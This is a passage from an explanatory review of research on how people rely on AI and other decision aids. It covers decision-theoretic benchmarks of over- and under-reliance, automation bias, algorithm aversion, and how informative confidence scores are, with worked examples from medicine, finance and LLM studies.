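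About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final choices, which the researchers could measure because they randomly assigned who saw which portfolio. Of the participants, 81% changed something, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's portfolio, typically by about half the distance. Many also made changes that the AI had not suggested. Choi and colleagues conclude that sorting people into those who accept AI advice and those who reject it gives a poor picture of its influence.

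Moving partway toward advice is a good way to reduce error when there is a true value to estimate, but a pension has no single correct allocation. In this experiment, people who partly accepted the advice took on part of the risk in whichever portfolio they were shown. The aggressive recommendation raised both expected return and volatility, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. Adding a short explanation did not measurably change how far people followed the recommendation. The models date from spring 2024, so the experiment is better evidence about how people use advice than about the quality of advice they would get today.

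People can also give advice about the right weight on average but the wrong weight in particular cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports that people give an algorithm's prediction a constant weight, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises this work as showing that people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

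Suppose that in one week out of four the shop manager learns about a large order in advance, which reduces the spread of their forecast errors from 12 to 4. If the manager's errors are unrelated to the program's, the best weight for the program in those weeks is only 14%. Averaging the two forecasts as usual gives a spread of 5.4 in those weeks, so the manager would do better to ignore the program and keep the spread at 4. But over all weeks, ignoring the program in only those weeks reduces the spread just from 7.3 to 7.1, because most of the error comes from weeks when the manager has no advance knowledge. A manager who can't tell the two kinds of week apart therefore loses little accuracy by averaging every time.

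### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who updates every probability correctly and then takes the best available action. This seems to conflict with the 1989 paper, in which looking at good advice makes a user less accurate.

The proof is short. Let *d* be a decision, *x* a possible piece of advice and *V*(*d*, *x*) the expected value of the decision once the reasoner has seen that advice. Then

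average over *x* of [best *d* for that *x*] ≥ best single *d* for the average over *x*

with *V* as the measure of value on both sides. The left side is the expected result of looking first, and the right side is the expected result of deciding without looking. After seeing any advice, the reasoner can still take the decision they would have taken without it, and they change it only if they expect to do better. The guarantee applies to the average over everything the advice might say. In a single case, an ideal reasoner can still follow misleading advice and regret it.

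The user in the 1989 example meets neither condition. An ideal reasoner who couldn't tell which advice was wrong would copy all of it, because the aid was more accurate than the user. The user instead rejected half of it at random and also spent time on it, and the lost time pushed their accuracy below its unaided level. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting advice at random can do this even when the advice takes no time.

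If considering advice takes time and the user has no way to judge it, an ideal reasoner would either copy the aid at once or never consult it, depending on whether the aid or the user is more accurate. Lehner and colleagues recommend the same.

Free advice is sometimes worth far more than the adviser's own record suggests to a reasoner who can use it properly. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and their errors are unrelated. If only one has examined the patient and raises the alarm, the chance of disease is just 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both examine the patient and raise the alarm, the chance is 83%, which could be high enough.

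To use advice this well, a person must know how reliable the advice and their own estimate are, and how the errors in the two are related. Amin and colleagues point out that people lack such detailed knowledge in most settings.

### What averaging can't guarantee

A user needs to know more than that each party's stated probabilities are accurate on average. The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, a fixed rule for combining such probabilities is sometimes less accurate than the *worst* party, unless it in effect always follows the same one. Guaranteeing that the rule matches the *better* party would be even harder.

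Their proof builds situations in which a given rule fails, and a small example of the same kind shows how averaging can go wrong. A doctor and a program each state the chance that a patient is ill, and the hospital treats anyone whose average is above 50%. In one group of 17 patients, the probabilities are as follows:

| Patients | True state | Doctor | Program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
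| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The doctor's and the program's probabilities are both accurate. Of the 15 patients to whom the doctor gives 80%, 12 are ill, and of the five to whom the program gives 40%, two are ill. With the same 50% cutoff, the doctor alone classifies 14 patients correctly and the program 15. The average of their probabilities classifies 14 correctly, because it is above 50% for all three healthy patients.

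If we add a second group of 17 patients in which the doctor and the program swap places, each is right about 29 of the 34 patients. Averaging their estimates gives the right answer for only 28, and so does following whichever of them is more confident.

Someone who knew how the two sets of probabilities fit together would get all 34 right. A patient with one rating of 80% and one of 40% is always healthy, even though neither rating is strong evidence of health and the doctor's rating in the first group points to illness. Good's ideal reasoner would know this, but a simple averaging rule doesn't take it into account.

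The average is nevertheless the better forecast in this example. With illness scored as 1 and health as 0, the mean squared error of the probabilities is 0.106 for each party alone and 0.081 for their average. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is always at least as good as the worse party on this measure. This guarantee holds for numerical estimates but is lost when the user, here the hospital, has to turn the probability into a yes-or-no decision, because a small shift across the 50% line reverses the answer.

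The theorem covers rules that use both the person's and the AI's probabilities in every case, and it does not show that complementarity is impossible. Averaging may work very well in a particular hospital, but accurate probabilities alone don't guarantee that in advance. Campagner and colleagues misstate both points when they describe the theorem as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that consider only the overall accuracy of the person and the AI.

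Even where the aim is a good forecast, the plain average of two probabilities may be too cautious. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and the doctor and the program both say 70%. If they used the same evidence, the chance of illness is 70%. If their evidence is completely separate, each opinion strengthens the other and the chance is 84%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar show that how far to push an average towards 0% or 100% depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. To estimate that overlap, or to discover a pattern like the one among the 34 patients, a hospital must record the doctor's and the program's probabilities for the same cases, along with the outcomes.

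## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance correctly

A hospital that keeps such records can also find out whether its doctors accept too much or too little of a program's advice, but it can't do this by counting the errors they accept. Suppose a program is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone in 60%, their errors are unrelated, and the doctor can't tell when the program is wrong. The doctor's best policy is to accept all the advice. Over-reliance commonly means accepting wrong advice, so this doctor's over-reliance rate is 100%. An equally skilled colleague who rejects half of the advice at random has a rate of only 50%, but is right in 75% of cases instead of 90%.

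### Outcomes and strategies

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the common definition "outcome-graded" because it judges each decision by how it turned out. They object that nobody can apply it until the result is known, and that it can classify identical decisions differently. Suppose a bank officer receives two loan applications with identical details and follows the same AI advice on both. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer's reliance on the AI counts as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second.

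Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, in which a user should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are, given what they know at the time. How demanding this standard is depends on what the user can know. Someone who knows only their own overall accuracy and the AI's should always rely on whichever is more accurate. But a photographer who has learned that automatic exposure fails in snow can do better by overriding it there and trusting it elsewhere.

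Judging users by how rarely they override an aid creates the opposite problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 scans are of children. The program gets 87 of the 90 adult scans right but only 3 of the 10 children's scans, while the radiologists get 8 of those 10 right. Radiologists who never override the program are right in 90 cases, but they would be right in 95 if they ignored it for children. A manager might still praise them for trusting it. Their over-reliance rate is 100%, the same as that of the doctor who accepted everything, although only the radiologists could have done better.

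A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists rejected fewer of their software's findings in the second year, which could have brought them closer to the best rate or taken them further from it.

### Comparing users with the best possible choice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea of a good strategy into numbers. In their framework, the person and the AI each give an answer, and the person then chooses between the two. They define reliance only over disagreements, because when both give the same answer, the final choice doesn't reveal whom the person followed:

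reliance = probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that the two answers differ

The baseline, *R*₀, is the accuracy of the user or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The benchmark, *R*, is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in similar cases, and always picks the likelier one. The best acceptance rate is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker sides with the AI. A real user over-relies if their acceptance rate is higher than this, and under-relies if it is lower.

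A user can also accept the right amount of advice but the wrong pieces of it. To separate these faults, Guo and colleagues calculate *R*ₘ, the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who has to accept exactly as much of the AI's advice as the real user did but can choose which advice to accept. If *B* is the real user's accuracy, then

*R* − *B* = (*R* − *R*ₘ) + (*R*ₘ − *B*)

The first bracket is the loss from accepting too much or too little advice, and the second is the loss from poor discrimination. To put different experiments on the same scale, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by *R* − *R*₀, the most that combining the two parties could add.

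Suppose a radiologist and a program disagree about whether 100 X-rays show a fracture, so exactly one of them is right each time. The X-rays fall into three types, and within each type nobody can tell which of the program's answers are wrong:

| Type of X-ray | Program right | Radiologist right | Benchmark: program's answers accepted | Best use of 60 acceptances | Real radiologist: program's answers accepted |
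|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, adult | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Blurred, adult | 18 | 12 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Child | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct final answers | | | 79 | 75 | 61 |

Always siding with the program gets 67 answers right, which is the baseline. Accepting all its answers about adults and none about children gets 79 right, which is the benchmark. The real radiologist accepts 60 answers instead of 80 and gets 61 right, 18 fewer than the benchmark. Four of those 18 are lost by accepting too few answers, and 14 by choosing poorly which ones to accept, such as half of those about children.

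The radiologist accepts too little of the program's advice, but the usual way of counting errors makes over-reliance look like the bigger problem. The radiologist accepts 16 of the program's 33 wrong answers (48%) and rejects 23 of its 67 correct ones (34%). Based on these rates, the hospital might urge more scepticism, even though the ideal decision-maker accepts 17 of the 33 wrong answers, one more than the radiologist.

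Measuring the loss in accuracy also shows how much a wrong acceptance rate matters. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, any acceptance rate gives the same expected accuracy, so a user who is 30 percentage points from a supposedly ideal rate loses none.

The split between the two losses doesn't show which change would help a user most. If the radiologist in the example accepted everything, they would gain six correct answers, more than the four the framework attributes to their acceptance rate. That figure of four assumes someone who chooses perfectly which advice to accept. For a user who chooses badly, the best acceptance rate may be much higher than the benchmark's. Guo and colleagues expect that efforts to reduce one loss will usually affect the other.

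### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments, including a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering their answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. Participants did better when told how accurate the AI was than when shown a heatmap of the words behind its answer. Both groups lost a similar amount from a wrong acceptance rate, but those who knew the accuracy lost less from poor discrimination.

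In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided such a mismatch by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants. One of their tasks used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, whether or not the AI explained its answers. Explanations raised their joint accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance.

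The reanalysis confirms that participants accepted the AI's answers more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this excess lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the gap between their accuracy and the ideal decision-maker's came from poor discrimination, meaning that they followed the AI on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

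This finding depends on how well researchers can estimate the benchmark. When nearly every case is unique, a computer that learns the best choice from an experiment's results will partly learn which answers happened to be right. No participant could have known that, so the method exaggerates how much better people could have done. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results, then repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate. Poor discrimination was still the main source of loss, so that conclusion is fairly secure, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

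In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some answered before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had an acceptance rate closer to the best rate but slightly worse discrimination. Participants gave probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. The results for probabilities deserve less weight because the framework assumes a choice between two answers, while someone estimating a probability can choose a figure in between. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

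In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people lost accuracy mostly because they were too reluctant to accept the AI's answers, and less because they were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself. It can cause errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

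Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured errors of commission in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from a decision aid made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

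These results show that wrong advice does harm, but they don't show that people accept too much advice overall. The pathologists' estimates improved on average with the AI. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency, since experts who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes do worse the second time even without advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first figure did. They interpret this as anchoring, in which people are pulled too far towards a number they have seen. But giving both figures equal weight can be the best policy, so to show a bias the researchers would have to compare the weight the experts gave the AI's figure with the weight it deserved.

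Users can also rely too little on automated advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's avoidance of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists reasons for such distrust, including past errors, users' overestimation of their own ability, a lack of explanation and general discomfort with automation.

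Losing trust in an aid after an error is a mistake only if following the aid would still work better than ignoring it. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were right to become more sceptical of an adviser that had misled them every time. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also showed that people do not always give less weight to a machine's advice.

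Many professionals neglect decision aids for no obvious reason. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a formula for detecting acute heart disease that doctors used for only 2.8% of patients once it became optional. In another study it cites, only two of 91 auditors consistently used a formula for rating bonds. Nearly all American emergency physicians in a survey knew a simple, effective rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. These figures don't show why professionals neglected the aids. The effort of using a formula could explain the neglect as easily as distrust of it could.

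### Overconfidence

Sieck and Arkes tested whether people neglect decision aids because they overestimate their own judgment. They gave students five facts about each prospective juror and asked whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. The students could look up the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. In the third experiment, an ordinary group consulted it in 48% of cases and got 64% of all cases right. When they went against the equation, they believed they were right 61% of the time but were actually right about 25% of the time.

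A second group first studied graphs comparing their confidence with their accuracy in a practice round, then answered questions about the graphs from memory. These students consulted the equation in 68% of cases, agreed with it in 87%, compared with 78% in the first group, and were right in 68%. The feedback came before they had seen the equation and concerned only their own judgment, so the higher agreement is good evidence that overconfidence causes some of the neglect. Overconfidence doesn't explain all of it, because the second group's accuracy was still nine percentage points below the equation's.

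In two earlier experiments in the series, telling students the correct answers didn't make them less overconfident, and neither did a weaker version of the graphs. Students asked to track their own performance consulted the equation more often but were just as overconfident as before. Sieck and Arkes suggest that these students may simply have become more familiar with the equation.

Knowledge of a subject can have a similar effect to overconfidence. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people guessed which of three baseball players had won an award, with the help of a rule they knew was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and did worse. The pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, also relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while working with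 the AI relied on it more, perhaps because its support made them confident.

### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people defer to an aid more often. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time pathologists had for half of the images. Under time pressure, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight. They didn't abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often, but when they did, their final figures were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

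Even a clear increase in reliance under time pressure might be sensible, because hurried users are usually less accurate alone, and the best acceptance rate rises as a user's own accuracy falls. To tell whether the pathologists relied on the AI too much under pressure, researchers would need a separate benchmark for the timed images, based on how well the pathologists did alone with the same time limit.

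### Blame

A doctor may also accept or reject advice for fear of what others will think if the patient comes to harm. In *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent 1,000 jury-eligible American adults a filmed malpractice trial about a patient with possible appendicitis, and 655 returned usable answers. In some versions the physician used the Alvarado Score, a checklist for estimating how likely appendicitis is, and either followed its recommendation or defied it. The patient suffered the same harm in every version.

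Jurors were more likely to find that the physician had failed to meet the standard of care if the physician had used the score and then ignored it when it indicated appendicitis. Ignoring a score that pointed away from appendicitis didn't have this effect. But among the 249 jurors who found the physician at fault, those judging a physician who had used the score and ignored it chose harsher punishments, whichever way it had pointed.

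A physician who expects such treatment has a reason to accept advice even when they have good grounds to reject it, or to avoid consulting the aid at all. The jurors saw only a case that ended badly, and no court would hear about the patients the physician had helped by overriding the score. But the study used mock jurors in 2006 and didn't measure how physicians behave.

Expecting blame can also lead people to reject advice, as it does for the workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* whose evaluators penalise visible reliance on AI. An employer who wants better decisions therefore needs to know which choice its staff expect to be blamed for. If they accept too little advice, that doesn't prove they distrust the aid, because they may be avoiding blame.

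### What studies of language models measure

Researchers have not settled on a definition of reliance on AI, and the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use three. Ten use the common definition, which compares the person's final answer with the AI's advice. Another ten count only cases where exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the AI's, is correct, and measure how often people switch to correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice. The other two measure whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

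These definitions can classify the same event differently. If a person and an AI both start with a wrong answer and the person keeps it, this is over-reliance under the first definition, even though the AI didn't change the person's answer. The second definition excludes this case. If a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, this is "beneficial over-reliance" under the third definition but appropriate under the other two.

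All three score a decision by its outcome, so none identifies the best acceptance rate. Raees and Papangelis also found that 13 of the experiments measured over-reliance separately, but only eight measured under-reliance separately. Twenty used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring lawyers' reliance on AI by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Those two rates are a good start, but a law firm would also need to know how accurate the AI and the lawyers are to tell whether the lawyers should accept more of the AI's output.

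Planting errors in the advice creates a further difficulty. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard LSAT questions each, along with two numerical puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. Bo and colleagues compare this with a "best possible" 62.1%, the accuracy if participants had chosen the right answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had given it. No real user could count on reaching that figure, because it assumes perfect hindsight. Participants also did slightly worse than if they had always copied the advice, which would have given about 50%.

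Someone who knows from experience that a chatbot is usually right will accept most of its advice in an experiment with planted errors, and the researchers will record a lot of over-reliance. The same habit may be close to ideal at home, where the model makes fewer mistakes. Such an experiment can measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, but whether they accept too much in daily life depends on how often the model they use is wrong. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't reflect GPT-4o's real performance.

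### A medical example

Over-reliance can look like the main danger even when users accept too little advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

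Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where only they were right. Both rates are about 64%, which Chanda and colleagues regard as discriminating use of the advice. They were more concerned about the effect of citations. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it.

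Comparing the physicians with a policy of always accepting CORA's answer changes the picture:

| Cases where only one was right at first | CORA right | Physician right | Correct after the physician decided | Correct if the physician always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician saw a supporting source | 121 | 23 | 101 | 121 |
| Physician saw no supporting source | 50 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 171 | 48 | 141 | 171 |

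Even when physicians saw no support for CORA's answers, CORA was right twice as often as they were. If they had always accepted its answers, they would have gotten ten more right in those cases and another 20 where they did see support. Physicians changed 15 answers from right to wrong because a source seemed convincing. Those were real harms, but accepting supported answers was still the right policy, and physicians did so too rarely. Across all 736 decisions, the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it.

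Always accepting CORA's answers was not necessarily the physicians' best strategy. They may have had other grounds for doubting an answer, and a physician who used those well could have been more accurate than CORA. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions, and the researchers chose questions for which CORA had found enough relevant material. The finding about citations matters even though these physicians accepted too little advice, because the same trust in citations could make users of a less accurate system worse off.

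### What the measures miss

Most conversations with a language model don't end in a choice between two answers. A user may ask for a plan, argue with parts of it and write something that resembles neither their own first draft nor the model's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes tracking the model's influence from turn to turn and measuring how far the final text differs from each draft. It also suggests recording whether users check sources, and comparing how often they rely on the model with how often it is right.

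The same paper proposes to judge open-ended uses by their results, if necessary days or weeks later. Someone who relies on a model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted would count as over-reliant. This brings back the problem with outcome grading, because a person who follows sound career advice and is unlucky would count as over-reliant even if every alternative had a smaller chance of success.

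Incident reports can show where checking failed, but they also cannot establish whether users as a whole check too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* used three language models to look for over-reliance among 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number showing over-reliance had grown as people used AI more. Such a database contains failures, and people don't file a report when they accept good advice or when they reject it and do worse.

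Users' behaviour during a conversation might indicate over-reliance better than results do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that measures based on results can't distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", and looks for signs of over-reliance in how people interact with the model. This distinction could help a designer decide which users need help. But a user who accepts a highly accurate model's answers without checking them may be saving time sensibly, so passive behaviour alone doesn't establish over-reliance either.

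Time and effort are also missing from most measures. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity is a yes-or-no test that ignores the size of the gain and what it took to achieve. A team can pass with a tiny improvement that took hours of checking, or because an inaccurate person and an inaccurate AI are slightly less inaccurate together than either is alone. In one trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it but took longer. Guo and colleagues' framework could in principle include time and effort, because it can score decisions by any measure of value, but their three reanalyses didn't count time.

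Every benchmark of this kind also requires someone to eventually establish which answers were right. For recommendations where that is impossible, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes "reliance certificates", which are based on probing a model's recommendation in different contexts. A weak certificate might prompt a user to seek human review, but how people should use them is still an open question.

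## Helping users know when to ignore the aid

In 1989, Lehner and colleagues proposed three ways to help users tell when to reject advice. Designers can teach users how the aid works, build in rules that flag doubtful advice, or make users aware of biases in their own thinking. They called these methods relatively simple, but cited an experiment for only the first. They also noted that few designers were trying to help users recognise an aid's likely errors, and that developers who want an organisation to adopt their product are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

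Any of these remedies might help users tell good advice from bad, or might only make them accept more or less of both, which can still be useful. If users can't tell the two apart at all, accepting more advice from an aid that is more accurate than they are can raise their accuracy to the aid's level but not above it.

### Teaching users how the aid works

The experiment that Lehner and colleagues cite is by Lehner and Zirk (1987). *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes how a person and an expert system had to solve problems together because neither had all the data. Some participants learned nothing about how the system reasoned. Others read about inference networks, which link pieces of evidence to conclusions, and saw a picture of one with a simple example. The second group performed better, whether or not the system's procedures matched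 their own.

Participants who understood the system did best when its procedures differed from theirs. That fits the argument about shared errors, since a system that works differently from its user has more to add.

The improvement that Lehner and colleagues call dramatic is weak evidence that training helped participants tell the system's right conclusions from its wrong ones. The participants and the system each had data the other lacked, so participants who understood the system may have done better by exchanging information with it rather than by spotting its errors. The participants were also not experts, and they learned a simple task in one brief session.

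Tolcott and colleagues tried a similar idea on eight Air Force specialists who choose targets for air strikes. Their expert system, simulated on paper, ranked enemy airbases by how many enemy flights an attack would prevent for each friendly flight it required. All eight specialists heard a briefing on the system, and four also received a one-page summary of its seven steps. Half of each group worked from maps and a separate data sheet for each base, as such specialists usually do. The others worked from large tables like those the system used. Everyone then had to explain why the system had ranked its top three targets so high.

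Specialists with the summary correctly judged 65% of the possible reasons for a ranking, compared with 56% for those without it. They also put 59% of pairs of airbase components in the right order of importance, while those without the summary got 49% right, no better than chance. But these differences were not statistically significant, and individual scores varied widely. One person with the summary judged fewer reasons correctly than three of the four people without it. The type of display made no consistent difference.

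The experiment measured whether people could explain a recommendation, but not whether they knew when it was wrong. The system happened to have a flaw that illustrates the difference. After scoring the answers, Tolcott and colleagues noticed that it gave a high priority to attacking unsheltered aircraft even at bases that had only one or two, which no reasonable planner would do. A specialist who knew about this flaw could have rejected that part of the plan and kept the rest. The summary described the calculation that caused the flaw, but it could not include a warning because the researchers had not yet noticed the problem.

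Telling users where an aid fails should therefore help more than telling them how it works. In the earlier example of a program that reads adults' scans well and children's scans badly, radiologists who ignore it for children reject seven of its ten wrong recommendations and only three of its 90 correct ones, so they are 21 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Someone who knows only that the program is right in 90% of cases can't reject recommendations this selectively.

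Modern tests offer some support for this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* lists information about an AI system's accuracy patterns among the interventions that have helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a study of intensive-care doctors, mentions promising results from descriptions of how a model behaves, but notes that the effects of this and other kinds of AI information often vary between settings.

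Such training also goes out of date. Tolcott and colleagues were mainly interested in systems that change as they learn, and recommended alerting users to every change and highlighting the data it affected. The same problem arises when a company updates a language model. A few months after a hospital teaches its staff where a model fails, new errors may have replaced the old ones.

### Flagging doubtful advice

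As a second remedy, Lehner and colleagues suggested that an aid could warn its user when a lot of data was missing, or when a small change in the data would change the recommendation. With such warnings, the user would not have to know anything about the aid's weaknesses in advance.

A warning is a reason to reject advice only if the user is more likely to be right than the flagged advice is. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and flags 15, of which only six are correct. A user who would get 60% of the flagged cases right can ignore the aid's advice on them and solve nine, which raises the total from 80 to 83. A user who would get only 40% right gains nothing by rejecting the flagged advice, and a user who would do worse than that should accept it despite the warning.

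Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to every answer instead of flagging a few. To help users decide which answers to ignore, the scores have to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Designers often try to make the scores well calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time, but calibration alone is not enough. An aid that is right in 70% of cases and displays 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

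Li and Steyvers call this property metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 when the scores don't help tell correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 when they separate the two perfectly. Designers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling the scores. Rescaling does not usually change which answers rank highest, so improving the AUC typically means changing the model or its training.

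The AUC determines how much of the advice an ideal user should accept. Suppose the scores for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves (on a log-odds scale) whose centres lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then *d* is √2·*z*(AUC), with *z* as in the formula for *d′*. An ideal user rejects every answer whose score is too low to beat their own accuracy, *u*, which gives

1 − *h* = Φ(*t*) and 1 − *f* = Φ(*t* + *d*), where *t* = [ln odds(*u*) − ln odds(*a*)] / *d* − *d*/2

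Φ is the area under the standard normal curve below a given point, and *h*, *f* and *a* are defined as before. Putting *h* and *f* into the second equation of the 1989 paper, with *u* in place of *r*, gives the accuracy of user and aid together.

Suppose a user is right in 57% of cases and an aid in only 55%, but the aid's scores have an AUC of 0.99. Then *d* is 3.29 and *t* is −1.62, so the user should reject about 5% of the correct advice and 95% of the wrong advice. Out of 100 cases, they accept 52 correct answers and two wrong ones. They solve 26 of the other 46 cases themselves, for a total of 78. With an aid that is right in 66% of cases but has an AUC of 0.76, the same user would reach only 71, seven fewer, even though this aid is 11 points more accurate.

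Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw those of an AI assistant, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds. Every participant worked with one of five assistants, and the formula gives the ideal result for each:

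| Assistant's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Participants alone | Ideal result | Participants with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The formula treats people as equally sure of all their answers, so someone who knows which of their answers are shaky can slightly exceed the "ideal".

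Greater acceptance can't explain these gains, because copying every answer from an assistant that is right 66% of the time gives 66% accuracy, and people who saw its most informative scores reached 78%. They must have rejected wrong answers much more readily than correct ones. Of the evidence for the three remedies, this shows most clearly that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

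The conditions were very favourable, though. The AUC was 0.99, which is close to perfect, and people could quickly learn what the scores meant because they saw the correct answer after every round, feedback that few doctors or loan officers get.

A more accurate aid must also have more informative confidence scores if users are to benefit from ignoring it at times. If the aid is right in 95% of cases and the user in 60%, with independent errors, perfect scores would let the user exceed the aid's accuracy by three percentage points. Scores with an AUC of 0.75 would add only about a hundredth of a point, because nearly all of even the aid's least confident answers are more likely to be right than the user's. An AUC of 0.90 would add half a point, and 0.99 would add about two.

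### Doubt in language models

Language models vary widely in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured this separation, as AUC, for 102 variants of openly available models, using the probabilities the models assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. On a test of reading comprehension, more accurate models generally had a higher AUC (the correlation was 0.84), but three versions of Llama had low accuracy and a high AUC. Accuracy alone is therefore an incomplete guide to how useful a model will be as an adviser.

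Those models, which included Llama-2 and Falcon, are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to the confidence of current ones. Chatbot users also don't usually see a model's internal probabilities, so they have to judge from the wording of an answer how much doubt it conveys. Li and Steyvers cite 2025 work by Steyvers and colleagues in which some models' written explanations conveyed confidence well enough to help people identify the correct answers. Other models' wording may not be as useful.

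An organisation can calculate the AUC for its own model by recording the model's stated confidence for a few hundred answers and later checking which were right. It should use the kind of cases it handles, because confidence scores that separate easy questions from hard ones in a broad test may not separate right answers from wrong ones when all the cases are hard.

### Making users aware of their own biases

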